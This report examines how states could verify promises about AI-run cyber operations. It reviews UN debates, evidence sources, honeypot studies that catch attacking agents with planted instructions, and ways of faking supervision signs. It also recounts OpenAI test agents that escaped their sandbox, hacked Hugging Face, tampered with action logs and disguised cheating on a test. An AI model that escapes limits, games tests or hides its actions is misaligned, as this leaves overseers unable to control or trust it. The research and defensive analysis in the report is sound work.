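# Verifying state compliance with restraints on AI-enabled cyber operations

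## What restraints have been proposed, and what would it mean to verify them?

Restraints on cyber operations are promises by states not to do certain things in cyberspace, or to do them only under stated conditions. The best-known are the eleven voluntary norms of responsible state behaviour that a United Nations group of governmental experts agreed on in 2015 and the General Assembly later endorsed. AI systems can now find software flaws and carry out much of a break-in by themselves, and governments and analysts have begun to discuss restraints that would cover such operations. Verifying a restraint means gathering evidence that lets one party judge whether another is keeping its promise. This is difficult because states run cyber operations in secret, so there is usually little evidence, and those who hold it often have reasons not to share it.

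### The norms of 2015

Three of the eleven norms matter most for AI-run operations. The first concerns attribution, or establishing who carried out or ordered a cyber operation. After an incident, states should "consider all relevant information", as the European Union's delegation restated the norm in the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026), a machine-made transcript. Under the second, a state should not conduct or knowingly support activity that "intentionally damages critical infrastructure or otherwise impairs the use and operation" of it. Under the third, states should share remedies and encourage what Albania's delegation called "responsible reporting of ICT vulnerabilities" (ICT means information and communications technologies).

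None of this is legally binding, and the wording leaves room for dispute. *Assessing Irresponsibility in Cyber Operations* (2025), a study from the European think tank Interface, points out that states have no common definition of critical infrastructure. Each state designates its own, and many do not publish the list. Germany's cybersecurity law covers only some of its hospitals, so on a literal reading, an attack that impaired a smaller one might not break the norm, even if patients died.

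### The July 2026 plenary

Diplomats now discuss the norms in the Global Mechanism, a permanent UN forum that replaced a series of temporary bodies. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* (2026) counts six rounds of expert groups since 2004 and two of an open-ended working group. The Mechanism held its first substantive plenary in New York from 20 to 24 July 2026, and AI came up throughout the debate on threats.

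Delegations disagreed about whether AI needs its own norms. China put AI first on its list of subjects for new norms and wanted a "barrier" for frontier models, the most capable ones. Türkiye suggested voluntary norms and safeguards for high-capacity models, and structured sharing of information on AI-enabled incidents, according to the United Nations transcript for 20 July. Switzerland saw no need for new norms or confidence-building measures because the existing ones are not specific to any technology. In the United Nations transcript for the morning of 21 July, the United States wanted states to carry out the eleven existing norms and called a binding agreement impossible while some members were attacking others. Russia pressed for binding agreements, according to *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), a report by NAMIB, a Russian information-security association.

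The eleven norms have no verification procedure. Vanuatu's delegate asked of them, "how do we know they are being met?", and the United Nations transcript contains only modest answers. The Netherlands wanted a voluntary instrument for self-reporting, modelled on an EU paper that lists laws, agencies and cooperation networks. Such a report can show that a state has set up an emergency response team, but not what its intelligence services have refrained from doing. Cuba asked for a binding instrument with "permanent monitoring", and suggested starting from the International Telecommunication Union's Global Cybersecurity Index. The index measures how well countries have organised their defences, so this proposal would not cover covert operations either.

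The Mechanism's thematic groups are due to meet from 7 to 11 December 2026. One of them will deal with emerging threats to critical infrastructure, according to *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* (2026), a summary by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute.

### Three restraints for AI

The first proposal is a supervision restraint, which would keep people in charge of intrusions carried out by AI agents. An agent is an AI model connected to tools that let it carry out a series of actions, such as scanning a network, writing attack code and copying files. The restraint would rule out autonomous intrusions, in which no person directs or approves any step after launch, but not supervised ones, in which a person directs or approves at least some of the steps.

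Analysts at Interface list seven "red flags" that mark a state-backed operation as irresponsible, including "losing operational control". The list is advice to operators and decision-makers and covers every kind of cyber operation. The case for applying it to AI rests partly on whether users can foresee a tool's effects. *The Impact of AI-Enabled Capabilities on the Application of International Law* (Lieber Institute, 2026) reports on a workshop where legal and technical scholars warned that malware that rewrites its own code without human intervention may have effects its users cannot foresee. The scholars disagreed about whether such tools raise new legal problems or only enlarge old ones.

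The effect of a restraint would depend heavily on its wording. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that a group, allegedly sponsored by the Chinese state, had used its Claude Code tool to break into companies and government agencies and extract data "with minimal human supervision". Because the operation still involved some supervision, a rule against autonomous intrusions alone would have permitted it. A stricter restraint would have to name the steps that need a person's approval.

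A proposed disclosure restraint would have states report the zero-days their AI finds instead of withholding them for their own use. Zero-days are software flaws unknown to those who could fix them. At the plenary, Costa Rica called for responsible vulnerability disclosure, and Italy called for coordinated disclosure procedures and legal safeguards for good-faith researchers. Neither singled out flaws found by a government's own AI. An obligation to report those flaws would go well beyond the 2015 norm, under which states need only encourage reporting. It is an idea for extending that norm and has no negotiated text.

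Switzerland's delegation said that AI models already overwhelm many software providers, especially open-source maintainers, and put timely repairs at risk. This would be a problem for any rule requiring states to report vulnerabilities, because a state could technically comply by sending thousands of reports at once to people who could not act on them.

States have said most about AI infrastructure, meaning AI laboratories, model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), and the data centres and platforms used to train and run models. Iran told the plenary that the United States and Israel had struck its data centres and "artificial intelligence infrastructure" in February 2026, in attacks that combined cyber and military means. Switzerland listed data centres, submarine cables and satellite networks as infrastructure under heightened threat. Mexico raised the security of models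 and their data, Colombia raised attacks on AI systems, and Estonia mentioned manipulation and poisoning (corrupting the data a model learns from). The delegations described these dangers but did not draft a commitment not to target AI infrastructure.

The existing norm against damaging or impairing critical infrastructure might give data centres some protection if governments designated them as critical infrastructure. But a spy who copies a model's weights causes neither damage nor impairment, and Interface describes espionage as something that states grudgingly accept from one another. Whoever drafts an infrastructure restraint will have to decide whether it also forbids stealing models.

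### What a verifier would have to show

Verifying whether a state complied with a restraint is different from attributing an operation to that state, though the two are easily confused. Suppose investigators prove that a ministry used an AI agent to break into a foreign bank. They have attributed the operation, but they still do not know whether the ministry kept a promise of human supervision, because that depends on what its operators did between the launch and the theft. Or suppose a ministry's AI finds a zero-day, and the ministry neither discloses nor uses it. The ministry has broken a promise to disclose, but there is no operation to attribute. The two tasks nearly coincide only for a promise not to attack AI infrastructure, because proving that a state ordered an attack on a data centre also proves that it broke the promise.

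Cuba has asked for, among other things, a multilateral and unbiased way to determine where incidents originate. This could help a great deal in verifying restraints on attacks against data centres. It would help less with verifying supervision, and not at all with withheld flaws that nobody has used.

Proving restraint is also harder than proving a breach, which takes only one well-documented operation. To prove restraint, a state would have to account for everything it did over some period, including operations that nobody noticed. Even if it had kept its promise and opened many files to inspectors, its rivals would still wonder whether it had withheld others.

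### Where the evidence lies

An AI-run intrusion, such as the one at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, can leave evidence in five places.

The victim has the traces left on the systems that the intruder entered, such as logs, altered files and malware. Governments see this kind of evidence most often, and some now compel its collection. A new Canadian law requires designated operators in finance, telecommunications and energy to report incidents within 72 hours. But victims can report only the intrusions they notice. Albania counted more than 17 million attempted attacks in 2026 and classed nine as confirmed incidents, and a careful intruder could go unnoticed among so many attempts. The participants in the Lieber Institute workshop expected AI to make operations even harder for victim states to detect.

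Network and cloud intermediaries, such as internet providers and hosting companies, have records of traffic and of who rented which server. Switzerland told the plenary that attackers commonly route operations through rented servers and hijacked consumer devices in third countries. The intermediaries' records can therefore tie several victims to one attacker. But these records are spread across jurisdictions, and a connection log looks much the same whether a person or an AI agent opened the connection.

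The AI developer may have telemetry, meaning records of accounts, prompts and tool calls (the model's requests to run a program or fetch a file). The developer can use these records to reconstruct an operation and see how often a person stepped in. It has no such records when the attacker uses an open-weight model, whose published parameters let anyone run it without the developer seeing.

The fullest record of an operation is on the attacker's own machines, which include staging servers and hold saved prompts and the agent's logs. Outsiders get this attacker-side evidence through a seizure, a leak, a mistake by the attacker or their own intrusion. It is the natural place to look for signs that a human gave approval, but whoever controls the machines can delete or forge the record.

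Finally, a verifier could look at the state's internal orders: authorisations, rules of engagement and decisions to keep a flaw secret. These orders may be the only written record that a flaw was withheld. The EU told the plenary that Russia's security services contract private companies for vulnerability research and malware development, so contractors, rather than ministries, may hold some of the relevant documents.

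Italy's delegate said that "no single affected party has complete visibility of the threat landscape". The same is true of individual operations, so a verifier will nearly always be working from incomplete evidence.

### How evidence shifts a probability

Bayes' rule, named after the eighteenth-century English clergyman Thomas Bayes, gives the weight that a fragment deserves. It starts from the probability that someone gave to a claim before seeing the evidence, known as the prior. Then it compares two numbers: how probable the evidence would be if the claim were true, and how probable it would be if the claim were false. The first divided by the second is the likelihood ratio, and

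odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio.

Odds of 1 to 1 are a probability of 50%, and odds of 4 to 1 are 80%.

Suppose a rival thinks a state is equally likely to be breaking its promise or keeping it. If the state is breaking it, outsiders have a 20% chance of seeing signs of this within a year. If the state is keeping it, there is still a 2% chance that misleading signs will appear. The likelihood ratio when signs appear is therefore 20 divided by 2, or 10, which moves the odds of a breach from 1:1 to 10:1, a probability of about 91%. If no signs appear during the year, the ratio in favour of compliance is 98 divided by 80, or about 1.2, and the rival's confidence that the state is complying rises only from 50% to 55%.

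These figures are invented, but whenever breaches are hard to detect and false alarms are rare, a rival learns a great deal from an alarm and very little from the absence of one. The table shows the same calculation for other probabilities of detection, with the prior and the 2% false-alarm rate unchanged.

| Chance that outsiders see signs of a real breach | Probability of a breach once signs appear | Probability of compliance after a quiet year |
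|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50% | 50% |
| 20% | 91% | 55% |
| 90% | 98% | 91% |

In the top row the signs are as likely under compliance as under breach, so neither an alarm nor silence changes anything.

How often signs mislead matters as much as how often breaches are detected. At the plenary, Iran complained of "false flag operations and fabricated attribution", meaning attackers who plant clues pointing to someone else and governments that invent a culprit. If misleading signs were 10% likely in the example, an alarm would raise the probability of a breach to only 67%.

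The result also depends on the rival's prior belief, since a rival who begins 90% sure that the state is cheating will still be 88% sure after the quiet year. Five quiet years would raise the undecided rival's confidence in compliance to 73%, but only if each year gave outsiders an independent chance to catch a breach. If the state has found a method that outsiders cannot detect, the fifth quiet year adds almost no evidence to the first.

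## Can investigators tell an autonomous intrusion from a supervised one?

Investigators who examine a hacked system can often tell that an AI agent broke in, and sometimes which model it used. They can rarely tell whether a person was supervising it, because the victim's systems record the agent's commands but not whether a person approved them. This makes any promise to keep people in charge of AI-run intrusions very hard to verify.

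Public reports of "autonomous" attacks often mix up three comparisons: an AI agent with a person at a keyboard, an AI agent with an ordinary script (a program that works through fixed steps), and an autonomous intrusion with a supervised one. Only the third is relevant to the promise.

### Signs on the victim's systems

The ratings in this table are rough judgements.

| Sign | AI agent or person? | AI agent or script? | Autonomous or supervised? |
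|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, regular commands | Useful | Weak | Weak |
| Many actions in parallel | Useful | Weak | Useful only against claims of very close supervision |
| Change of approach after a failure | Useful if very fast | Useful | Weak |
| Invented names and credentials | Some use | Some use | Weak |
| Style of generated code | Some use | None | None |
| Reaction to decoys and planted text | Useful with some models | Useful | None |

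Pace is the easiest of these to measure. *A Practical Honeypot-Based Threat Intelligence Framework for Cyber Defence in the Cloud* (2025) describes a honeypot, a decoy server meant to attract attackers, that logged 12,224 attempts to connect over SSH, the usual protocol for remote login. Most sessions lasted under five seconds, which suggests that scripts were running them. The reported mean of 4.23 seconds excludes sessions longer than 9.5 seconds as outliers, but those are the sessions in which a person might have been typing.

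AI agents are slower than scripts and much faster than people. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) describes one agent whose requests to a decoy mostly came three to nine seconds apart, several of them containing fifty or more words of new prose. Nobody types that fast, and a fixed script does not write new text on demand. But during the gaps between requests, a person may be deciding whether to approve the next step, or the model may just be generating text.

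When an intruder attacks many systems at once, a lone person is probably not typing each command, but scripts have always been able to do this too. Microsoft found that Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state, used AI agents to try to sign in to the cloud environments of more than 2,250 organisations, as The Hacker News reported in *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026). Even at that scale, one operator could have approved all the attempts in a single decision.

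A high volume of commands is evidence against a claim of very close supervision. If an agent issued 1,000 commands in an hour, and a person needed ten seconds to judge each one, approving them all would take nearly three hours. A government could not credibly claim that a single officer had approved every command. It could still claim that the officer had approved the target and the final theft, and nothing in the victim's logs would disprove that.

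Adaptation is a better way to tell agents from scripts. *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026) points out that a fixed attack sequence may continue against a decoy once it has started, whereas an AI agent can respond to new evidence and go elsewhere. People adapt too, so the sign of an agent is that it adapts within seconds. A supervised agent can adapt just as quickly if its supervisor lets it handle routine errors itself.

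Language models also make things up. Anthropic reported that in GTG-1002, the 2025 campaign against companies and government agencies, Claude sometimes claimed to have credentials that did not work. A victim could then see attempts to log in to accounts that never existed. Pasquini and colleagues used decoys to ask attacking agents which model they ran on. Of 16,925 answers, 7,854 named the wrong model, often one that its maker had already retired.

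Password-guessing scripts also try accounts that do not exist, but they usually take the names from lists. An invented account name that fits the victim's naming scheme is therefore better evidence of a language model than one that could have come from a list. It might also hint at light supervision, since a careful supervisor would catch some of these errors before the agent acted on them. But the victim cannot tell whether a careless supervisor missed the errors or there was no supervisor at all.

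Investigators can't tell from a program's code style whether a person or an AI ran it, even if the style suggests that AI wrote it. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks hackers, announced that criminals had a zero-day exploit that it believed they had developed with AI. According to the security blog Hive Security, the exploit was a Python script with long explanations of each step and tutorial-style comments. An operator can launch such a script by hand, and can first delete the comments that suggest AI wrote it.

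### What honeypot studies have measured

Decoys give investigators more control over what an intruder encounters. In an early attempt, Reworr and Volkov (2024), in *LLM Agent Honeypot*, put deliberately vulnerable servers online for Palisade Research, an organisation that studies the dangers of AI. The servers contained hidden instructions addressed to language models. Ordinary scripts ignore such text, but a curious person might follow it, so the researchers also timed the replies to help distinguish people from models. In about three months they recorded 8,130,731 interactions and found eight possible AI agents.

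A later, undated dashboard from Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot* project shows 16,629,593 interactions. Fourteen visitors passed the planted-text test, and three of those also passed the timing test. When agents are this rare, even a small error rate can produce more false alarms than detections. A test that misfired once in 100,000 interactions would have produced about 81 false alarms in the first study, ten times the number of agents it found. AI agents have since become much more common among attackers, which eases that problem.

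A visitor that obeys planted instructions is probably an AI, but it may only be indexing the page rather than attacking. In *Prompt Injection Experiment*, a test on ordinary web pages, OpenAI's crawler GPTBot acted on all three styles of planted instruction.

The newest attacking agents tend to recognise planted instructions. Pasquini and colleagues had five models attack a decoy containing a well-known one, which told the agent to report its model and framework. In 30 runs, no agent gave a true name. The agents responded 27 times, but only with empty messages, placeholders or a false name that the researchers had supplied. The researchers then read the agents' reasoning, excluding runs in which the agent had noticed the word "trap" in the server's name. In all 21 remaining runs, the agent identified the text as a planted instruction, and in 12 of them it also called the server a trap.

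The same team had much more success when it made identification a step in the attacker's task. It built decoy services holding passwords and keys that an attacker would want, and required visitors to complete ordinary-looking steps to get them. One service used MCP, a protocol that connects AI models to outside tools. Visitors had to give the name of their model, and the service rejected placeholders and retired names. This produced the true name in 14 of 15 runs with the same five models.

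The service then requested writing such as a log entry or a risk assessment. A classifier broke each text into sequences of two to five characters, gave more weight to the distinctive ones, and compared the result with stored profiles of known models. From the prose alone, it chose the right model out of 15 in about half of the runs, compared with 7% for guessing. The researchers were right in 90% to 92% of runs on two decoys when they used the declared name if it was valid and the prose otherwise. Accuracy hardly fell on an agent framework or a type of task left out of the training data.

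The researchers used a separate decoy to identify the agent framework, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. Because some frameworks mask passwords in what they pass to the model, the decoy leaked three credentials in different formats, and the researchers checked which one came back and whether it had been shortened. They also held one request open for 150 seconds to see when the framework would time out, and checked whether several requests arrived together or one by one. These probes identified the correct framework out of four in 92% of runs.

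Every attacker in the study was an AI agent that the researchers had given a task and left to carry out on its own. They tested no human intruders or supervised agents. The results show that a defender can tell one model or framework from another, but the study did not measure how often a defender would mistake a supervised agent for an autonomous one.

*Hacking the Hackers* (2026), a white paper from the security company Horizon3.ai, compares 10,962 decisions by 21 AI models with the choices of 47 human red-teamers, who attack systems to test them. The company concluded that deception still works on AI, though for different reasons than on people. If so, an intruder's reactions to decoys might help investigators tell an AI agent from a person. The comparison does not cover a person and an agent working together, which a supervision restraint would require.

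An operator's instructions can change how an AI intruder reacts to decoys. *Rouxii* (Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) tested an AI attacker built to recognise deception. According to Pasquini and colleagues, it correctly identified open-source honeypots in 97% of cases when its prompt listed clues to look for, and in 19% without them. An intruder that backs away from a decoy may therefore be following an instruction in its prompt, with no human supervising it.

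Outside the laboratory, researchers usually do not know whether an intruder was autonomous or supervised. One security researcher reported a visitor that sent 58 requests to a honeypot in 19 minutes, according to a summary on the news aggregator daily.dev. It switched between tools, picked up fake credentials hidden in a web page, changed strategy partway through, and alternated between bursts and lulls. The researcher took the visitor for an autonomous agent. But a person could keep up the average pace of one request every twenty seconds, and a victim might also see lulls and a change of strategy if an operator stopped the agent and gave it new orders.

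### Why supervision leaves so little trace

An agent that waits for an operator to approve each exploit with a keypress sends the victim exactly the same bytes as an agent that needs no permission. The victim can observe only the delay, and a delay of a few seconds is hard to distinguish from the pauses when a model generates text or waits for a slow command.

An intrusion leaves the same traces on the victim's systems whether the operator stops watching after approving the launch or monitors every command without intervening. In both cases the intrusion is autonomous in the strict sense, because nobody directed or approved any step after launch. But if an operator was watching and could have stopped the agent at any time, a government might reasonably say that a person was in charge. The wording of the restraint would have to settle whether this counts as supervision, and even precise wording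 would not help the victim find out whether anyone was watching.

An invented example illustrates how weak the usual signs of autonomy are. An investigator knows that an AI agent carried out a break-in and puts the probability that it was autonomous at 30%, or odds of 3 to 7. The investigator then finds a burst of rapid, parallel commands in the logs. Such bursts appear in 90% of autonomous intrusions and 60% of supervised ones, so the likelihood ratio is 90 divided by 60, or 1.5. This raises the odds to 4.5 to 7, a probability of only 39%.

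Each additional sign of the same strength would help only a little, and the investigator would need eight independent ones to pass 90%. Speed, parallel activity and quick recovery from errors are not independent, because all three occur whenever a machine is issuing the commands. An investigator who sees one should expect the others, whether or not anyone was supervising.

The absence of a burst would be more informative. Bursts are missing from 10% of the autonomous intrusions and 40% of the supervised ones, so a slow attack without parallel commands would lower the probability of autonomy from 30% to about 10%. But this is also the easiest evidence to fake, since a state can slow its agents down. If it slowed enough of them that bursts appeared in only 60% of its autonomous intrusions, bursts would be equally common in both groups, and the investigator's estimate would stay at 30% whether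 or not the logs showed one.

Better evidence has to come from the systems that ran the agent. Schneider and Breitinger (2023), in *Towards AI forensics*, considered how an investigator might establish whether an AI system caused an incident. They listed several possible sources of evidence, including the system's training data, records of what it did, and access to the system itself. Their two detailed examples involve drones, and in both the investigator can examine the activity inside the drone's neural network. The victim of a remote intrusion normally has only an incomplete record of what the attacker did.

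### How investigators established autonomy in late 2026

In the best-documented finding of autonomy, investigators had part of the attacker's system. On 16 November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that hackers had begun to deploy autonomous frameworks made up of several agents. Its main example was a framework the team called exploit_agent, which was found on an exposed staging server, a machine that attackers use to prepare operations and store the results.

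The framework was connected to several language models, some running locally. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) describes how the framework compared the code of popular web applications before and after each security patch, worked out which flaw the patch had fixed, wrote an exploit for it and automatically ran the exploit against sites that had not yet installed the patch. Data stolen from victims was on the same server and suggested a particular interest in French media, entertainment and education websites.

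*Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) quotes Google's team describing the attack as automation "without a human in the loop for the first time". Two months earlier, the team had reported seeing no fully autonomous pipeline used against real targets. It did not name a group or state behind the attack. The label "Russian-speaking" is based on comments in the code, including an instruction for the user to enter access keys "right here, not in the chat".

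The design of exploit_agent is strong evidence that it could run without a person, but weaker evidence that nobody stepped in during any particular break-in. To establish that nobody did, investigators would want the server's records of operator logins, chat messages and launch times, which could show, for instance, that exploits were launched while nobody was connected. Neither Riley nor Otto mentions such records or says how many intrusions there were.

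The stolen data shows that someone had used the server against real victims, but the server also held scripts that an operator could have run by hand to guess passwords and install webshells (small programs that give an intruder continued access to a website). The comment about access keys shows that a person had to set up the system, and perhaps that there was a chat window for giving it orders. A verifier would want to know what, if anything, someone typed there after launch.

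In a similar, earlier case from the same team, an attacker broke into an organisation's cloud systems in the second quarter of 2026 and used an AI coding chatbot to build a pipeline for finding weaknesses and collecting passwords. According to CyberInsider, written playbooks let the AI agents manage scans, fix errors and change addresses without "continuous human input". SiliconANGLE reports that the traffic left from the victim's own addresses, so the attacker was working from inside the victim's systems. This may explain how investigators learned what the playbooks contained. The playbooks record what the agents were supposed to do, but an operator may still have intervened.

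Three European governments issued notices in the week after Google's report, and none supplied comparable evidence. Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirmed the country's first cases on 24 November in *Cyberattacks involving AI agents*. It wrote that attackers had broken in "with the assistance of an AI agent", which could describe either a supervised or an autonomous intrusion. It explained in general terms that such agents can look for flaws, choose tools and plan their next steps, but it published no logs and did not explain how it had recognised the agents. The NCSC does share technical indicators with operators of critical infrastructure, who may know more than the public.

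Two days later the agency's director counted five attacks, four of them successful. According to the earlier notice, the agents had succeeded in every known case. The Hacker News found no explanation for the change in *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). Nobody has publicly identified the attackers. Their tools are also unknown, since the notice listed the frameworks ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI only as examples.

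The strongest claim came from Italy's incident response team, CSIRT Italia, which said that in cases it had observed itself, agents broke into a large number of systems within a few hours, adapted within seconds and ran in parallel without human input, according to The Hacker News. These behaviors are good reasons to suspect AI agents, but they do not establish that there was no human input, and the article gives no separate evidence of that. CSIRT Italia also warned that each action looked like normal traffic on its own, so defenders had to examine the origin, frequency and order of requests. These checks help defenders notice an attack, but the order of requests would not show whether a person or an agent had chosen it.

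Britain's agency, also called the National Cyber Security Centre, was more cautious in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, it reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September and named ARTEX as the framework receiving most attention. The attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness, and their tools gave them no capability that a typical attacker lacked. The agency based these findings on incidents reported by organisations in several sectors. According to Faisal (2026), in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*, some attackers gained a foothold for further "agent- or human-driven activity". That wording leaves open whether a person took over once the agent was inside.

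American officials have described the same tools differently. On 5 December the FBI warned that ARTEX and similar frameworks were automating intrusions from reconnaissance to data theft, but The Hacker News reported that human attackers were still directing the campaigns. In the campaigns documented so far, people had chosen the targets and overseen the runs. Anthropic can see how customers use its models, and its September 2026 threat report likewise found people setting targets and reviewing stolen data.

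The Italian and American accounts may both be right. A person can choose a target before launch and then leave the agent alone, so one official may call the operation human-directed while another calls it autonomous. "Overseeing" is also vague, since it could mean approving each exploit or glancing at a screen. A verifier would need to learn what people did after launch before using any of these notices to decide whether a state had kept its promise.

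### Faking the signs

A state that had promised to supervise its agents would have reason to make autonomous ones look supervised. It could add irregular pauses, keep the agents to office hours and have them attack one target at a time. Researchers already use such imitation to test security software. *QUACK! Making the (Rubber) Ducky Talk* (2026) deals with devices that pose as keyboards and type malicious commands. The test sessions keep the keys that real people pressed but replace the timing, using methods that range from random delays to models trained on human typing. An agent that sends whole commands over a network has less to imitate, because the victim does not see individual keystrokes.

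Other attackers might want a supervised intrusion to look autonomous. They could be trying to frame a rival that had promised supervision, or claim that their own software had acted without orders, an excuse that sounds less far-fetched since an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The tools for this are easy to get. The developers' copy of ARTEX disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October, but The Hacker News reported a count of 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible online between June and late November, 7,596 of which first appeared after the removal. Some belong to legitimate security testers. Anyone could run the framework while approving every step, and a victim who found its traces would learn little about the operator.

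It is somewhat harder for attackers to hide which model they used. Pasquini and colleagues instructed agents running on six models to give a false name, and the agents did so in 92% of runs. Accuracy based on declared names fell from 95% to 8%, while the accuracy of a classifier that used only the agents' prose fell from 81% to 77%. But the researchers did not ask the agents to copy another model's style, so an attacker who did might fool the classifier more often. Correctly identifying an open-weight model such as DeepSeek also would not show that the attacker was in China.

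The best-known precedent for planted evidence is Olympic Destroyer, malware that disrupted computer systems at the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea. Parts of it resembled the work of Lazarus, a North Korean hacking group. The most persuasive clue was that its "Rich header", a record that Microsoft's programming tools leave in the software they build, matched that of an earlier Lazarus program. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky then noticed that the header did not fit the rest of the file, because a newer version of the tools had produced the code. Someone had copied the header from the Lazarus program. In 2020 the United States charged officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, over the attack.

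Kaspersky could expose the forgery because the false clue contradicted something else in the same file. Artificial pauses between an agent's commands might not contradict anything on the victim's systems, which don't record how long the model took to respond or whether anyone was at the console. Investigators would have to compare the pauses with the agent's own logs, and an attacker who expected them to obtain those logs could forge them too.

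## Who knew what in the July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion?

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws, and had not intended them to attack anyone. The agents left their test environment without permission, and some tried to tamper with the records of their actions.

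Investigators rarely learn whether their early conclusions about an intrusion were right, because the operator seldom comes forward. In this case the operator did, and both companies published accounts of what they knew and when. Readers can therefore compare what the victim worked out alone with the operator's records.

### Two separate investigations

The table follows Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

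| Date | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Late May to 7 July | Knew nothing | Saw agents communicating and going online without permission, investigated two alerts, then resumed testing |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents were inside its systems | Did not know |
| 16 July | Announced that an autonomous agent had broken in, but did not know which model | Learned that Hugging Face had suffered an attack |
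| 17 July | Heard from OpenAI as a customer | Asked whether the attack had affected its own data |
| 19 July | Still did not know the operator | Received an alert about its agents, but saw no link to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | Compared evidence with OpenAI | Found that its agents were probably responsible |
| 21 July | Operator publicly known | Admitted its role |

Other accounts support the later dates. *OpenAI took days to realize its own AI agent breached Hugging Face*, a Reuters report carried by Calcalist, cites Hugging Face's co-founder and three people familiar with the investigation, who said the companies first discussed the attack around 20 July. OpenAI said the reporting contained "several inaccuracies" but would not specify them. The contact on 17 July fits this account, since OpenAI was then asking only what any worried customer would ask.

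Hugging Face had told law enforcement about the break-in by 16 July. According to Calcalist, the FBI heard about it before OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about OpenAI's role. For several days, then, American investigators had a report of an attack by an unknown party, while OpenAI, also in the United States, did not know it was responsible.

### What the victim worked out alone

Hugging Face concluded that the attacker was autonomous before any suspect was publicly known. Its 16 July statement said that an AI agent system had driven the intrusion "end to end", with thousands of actions spread over many short-lived computing environments. The number and spread of the actions alone would not have ruled out a human supervisor.

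Hugging Face had better evidence than most victims. Its later technical timeline, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), reconstructs about 17,600 actions, mostly from the agent's own logs. The agent had used a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) at another company as its base, and Hugging Face retrieved some of the logs from there while fighting the intrusion. Its staff then matched them with records from their own platform.

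The statement of 16 July already mentions an "attacker action log" of more than 17,000 events, so Hugging Face probably had most of this material when it called the attack autonomous. The reconstruction begins on 9 July, two days before the break-in, and Hugging Face's own records would have missed much of the preparation. In the best-known case of a victim recognising an autonomous intrusion, the victim therefore relied heavily on evidence from the attacker's side, which it obtained only because it reached the sandbox in time.

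Even with those logs, Hugging Face misjudged or could not establish several facts. It suggested the attacker was using either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight model. The agents actually ran on OpenAI's own models, mainly an unreleased one, with some safeguards switched off for the test. The technical timeline refers to "the agent", but OpenAI's records showed that about 700 agents took part.

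Hugging Face also seems to have misjudged the motive. It believed that the agent wanted to steal the answers to the test it was taking, and OpenAI at first gave the same explanation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that the agents could already produce the answers and mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored, so that they could pass off their cheating as legitimate work. The three researchers could see this because OpenAI had given them the agents' written reasoning. Commands on a hacked server show what an agent took, but they often fit several possible motives.

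### What the operator missed

OpenAI had evidence of trouble long before Hugging Face did. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents and using the internet without permission. On 27 June, staff traced a security alert to the test that later led to the intrusion, and advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July, after an outage, they found that agents had gained administrator control of an internal service. They repaired the service, revoked the agents' credentials and resumed testing on 7 July, but the agents were online again the next day.

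OpenAI said the leaders in charge of incident response did not understand the significance of the agents' messages. It conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". By Stanciuc's (2026) count in *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*, the company detected the problem about two months after the first message.

The alert on 19 July was partly good luck. It concerned later activity on OpenAI's own systems that was not part of the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had not misbehaved after 13 July, OpenAI might have taken much longer to discover the attack. OpenAI (2026) said in a public statement on 21 July that its security team had discovered "this anomalous activity internally", which a reader could take to mean that OpenAI had caught the attack itself.

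The company had the most complete records, but it took nine days after the first entry into Hugging Face to connect its agents with the break-in. People familiar with its testing told Reuters that it often ran several tests at once, producing more data than employees could follow in real time. A government agency running thousands of agents would have the same problem, and secrecy might make it worse by preventing the people who saw the warnings from discussing them with each other.

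### How the evidence matched

On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account at a third company. They contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace the credentials, and learned that it had already replaced two during its own investigation. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same third-party account.

Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, describes the news about the credentials as the moment when OpenAI realised it was responsible. OpenAI says more cautiously that the credentials raised the possibility that the companies were investigating the same incident, and that the server name and the storage account strengthened the connection. This caution makes sense because some of the credentials the agents used were already exposed on the internet, so two unrelated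 intruders could have had the same ones. An unrelated intruder is much less likely to have also used the same storage account and left behind the name of an OpenAI server.

At first, Hugging Face had clues that it had not publicly tied to anyone, and OpenAI knew that its agents had misbehaved but knew of no victim outside the company. Once the two companies compared their evidence, they connected the cases in less than a day.

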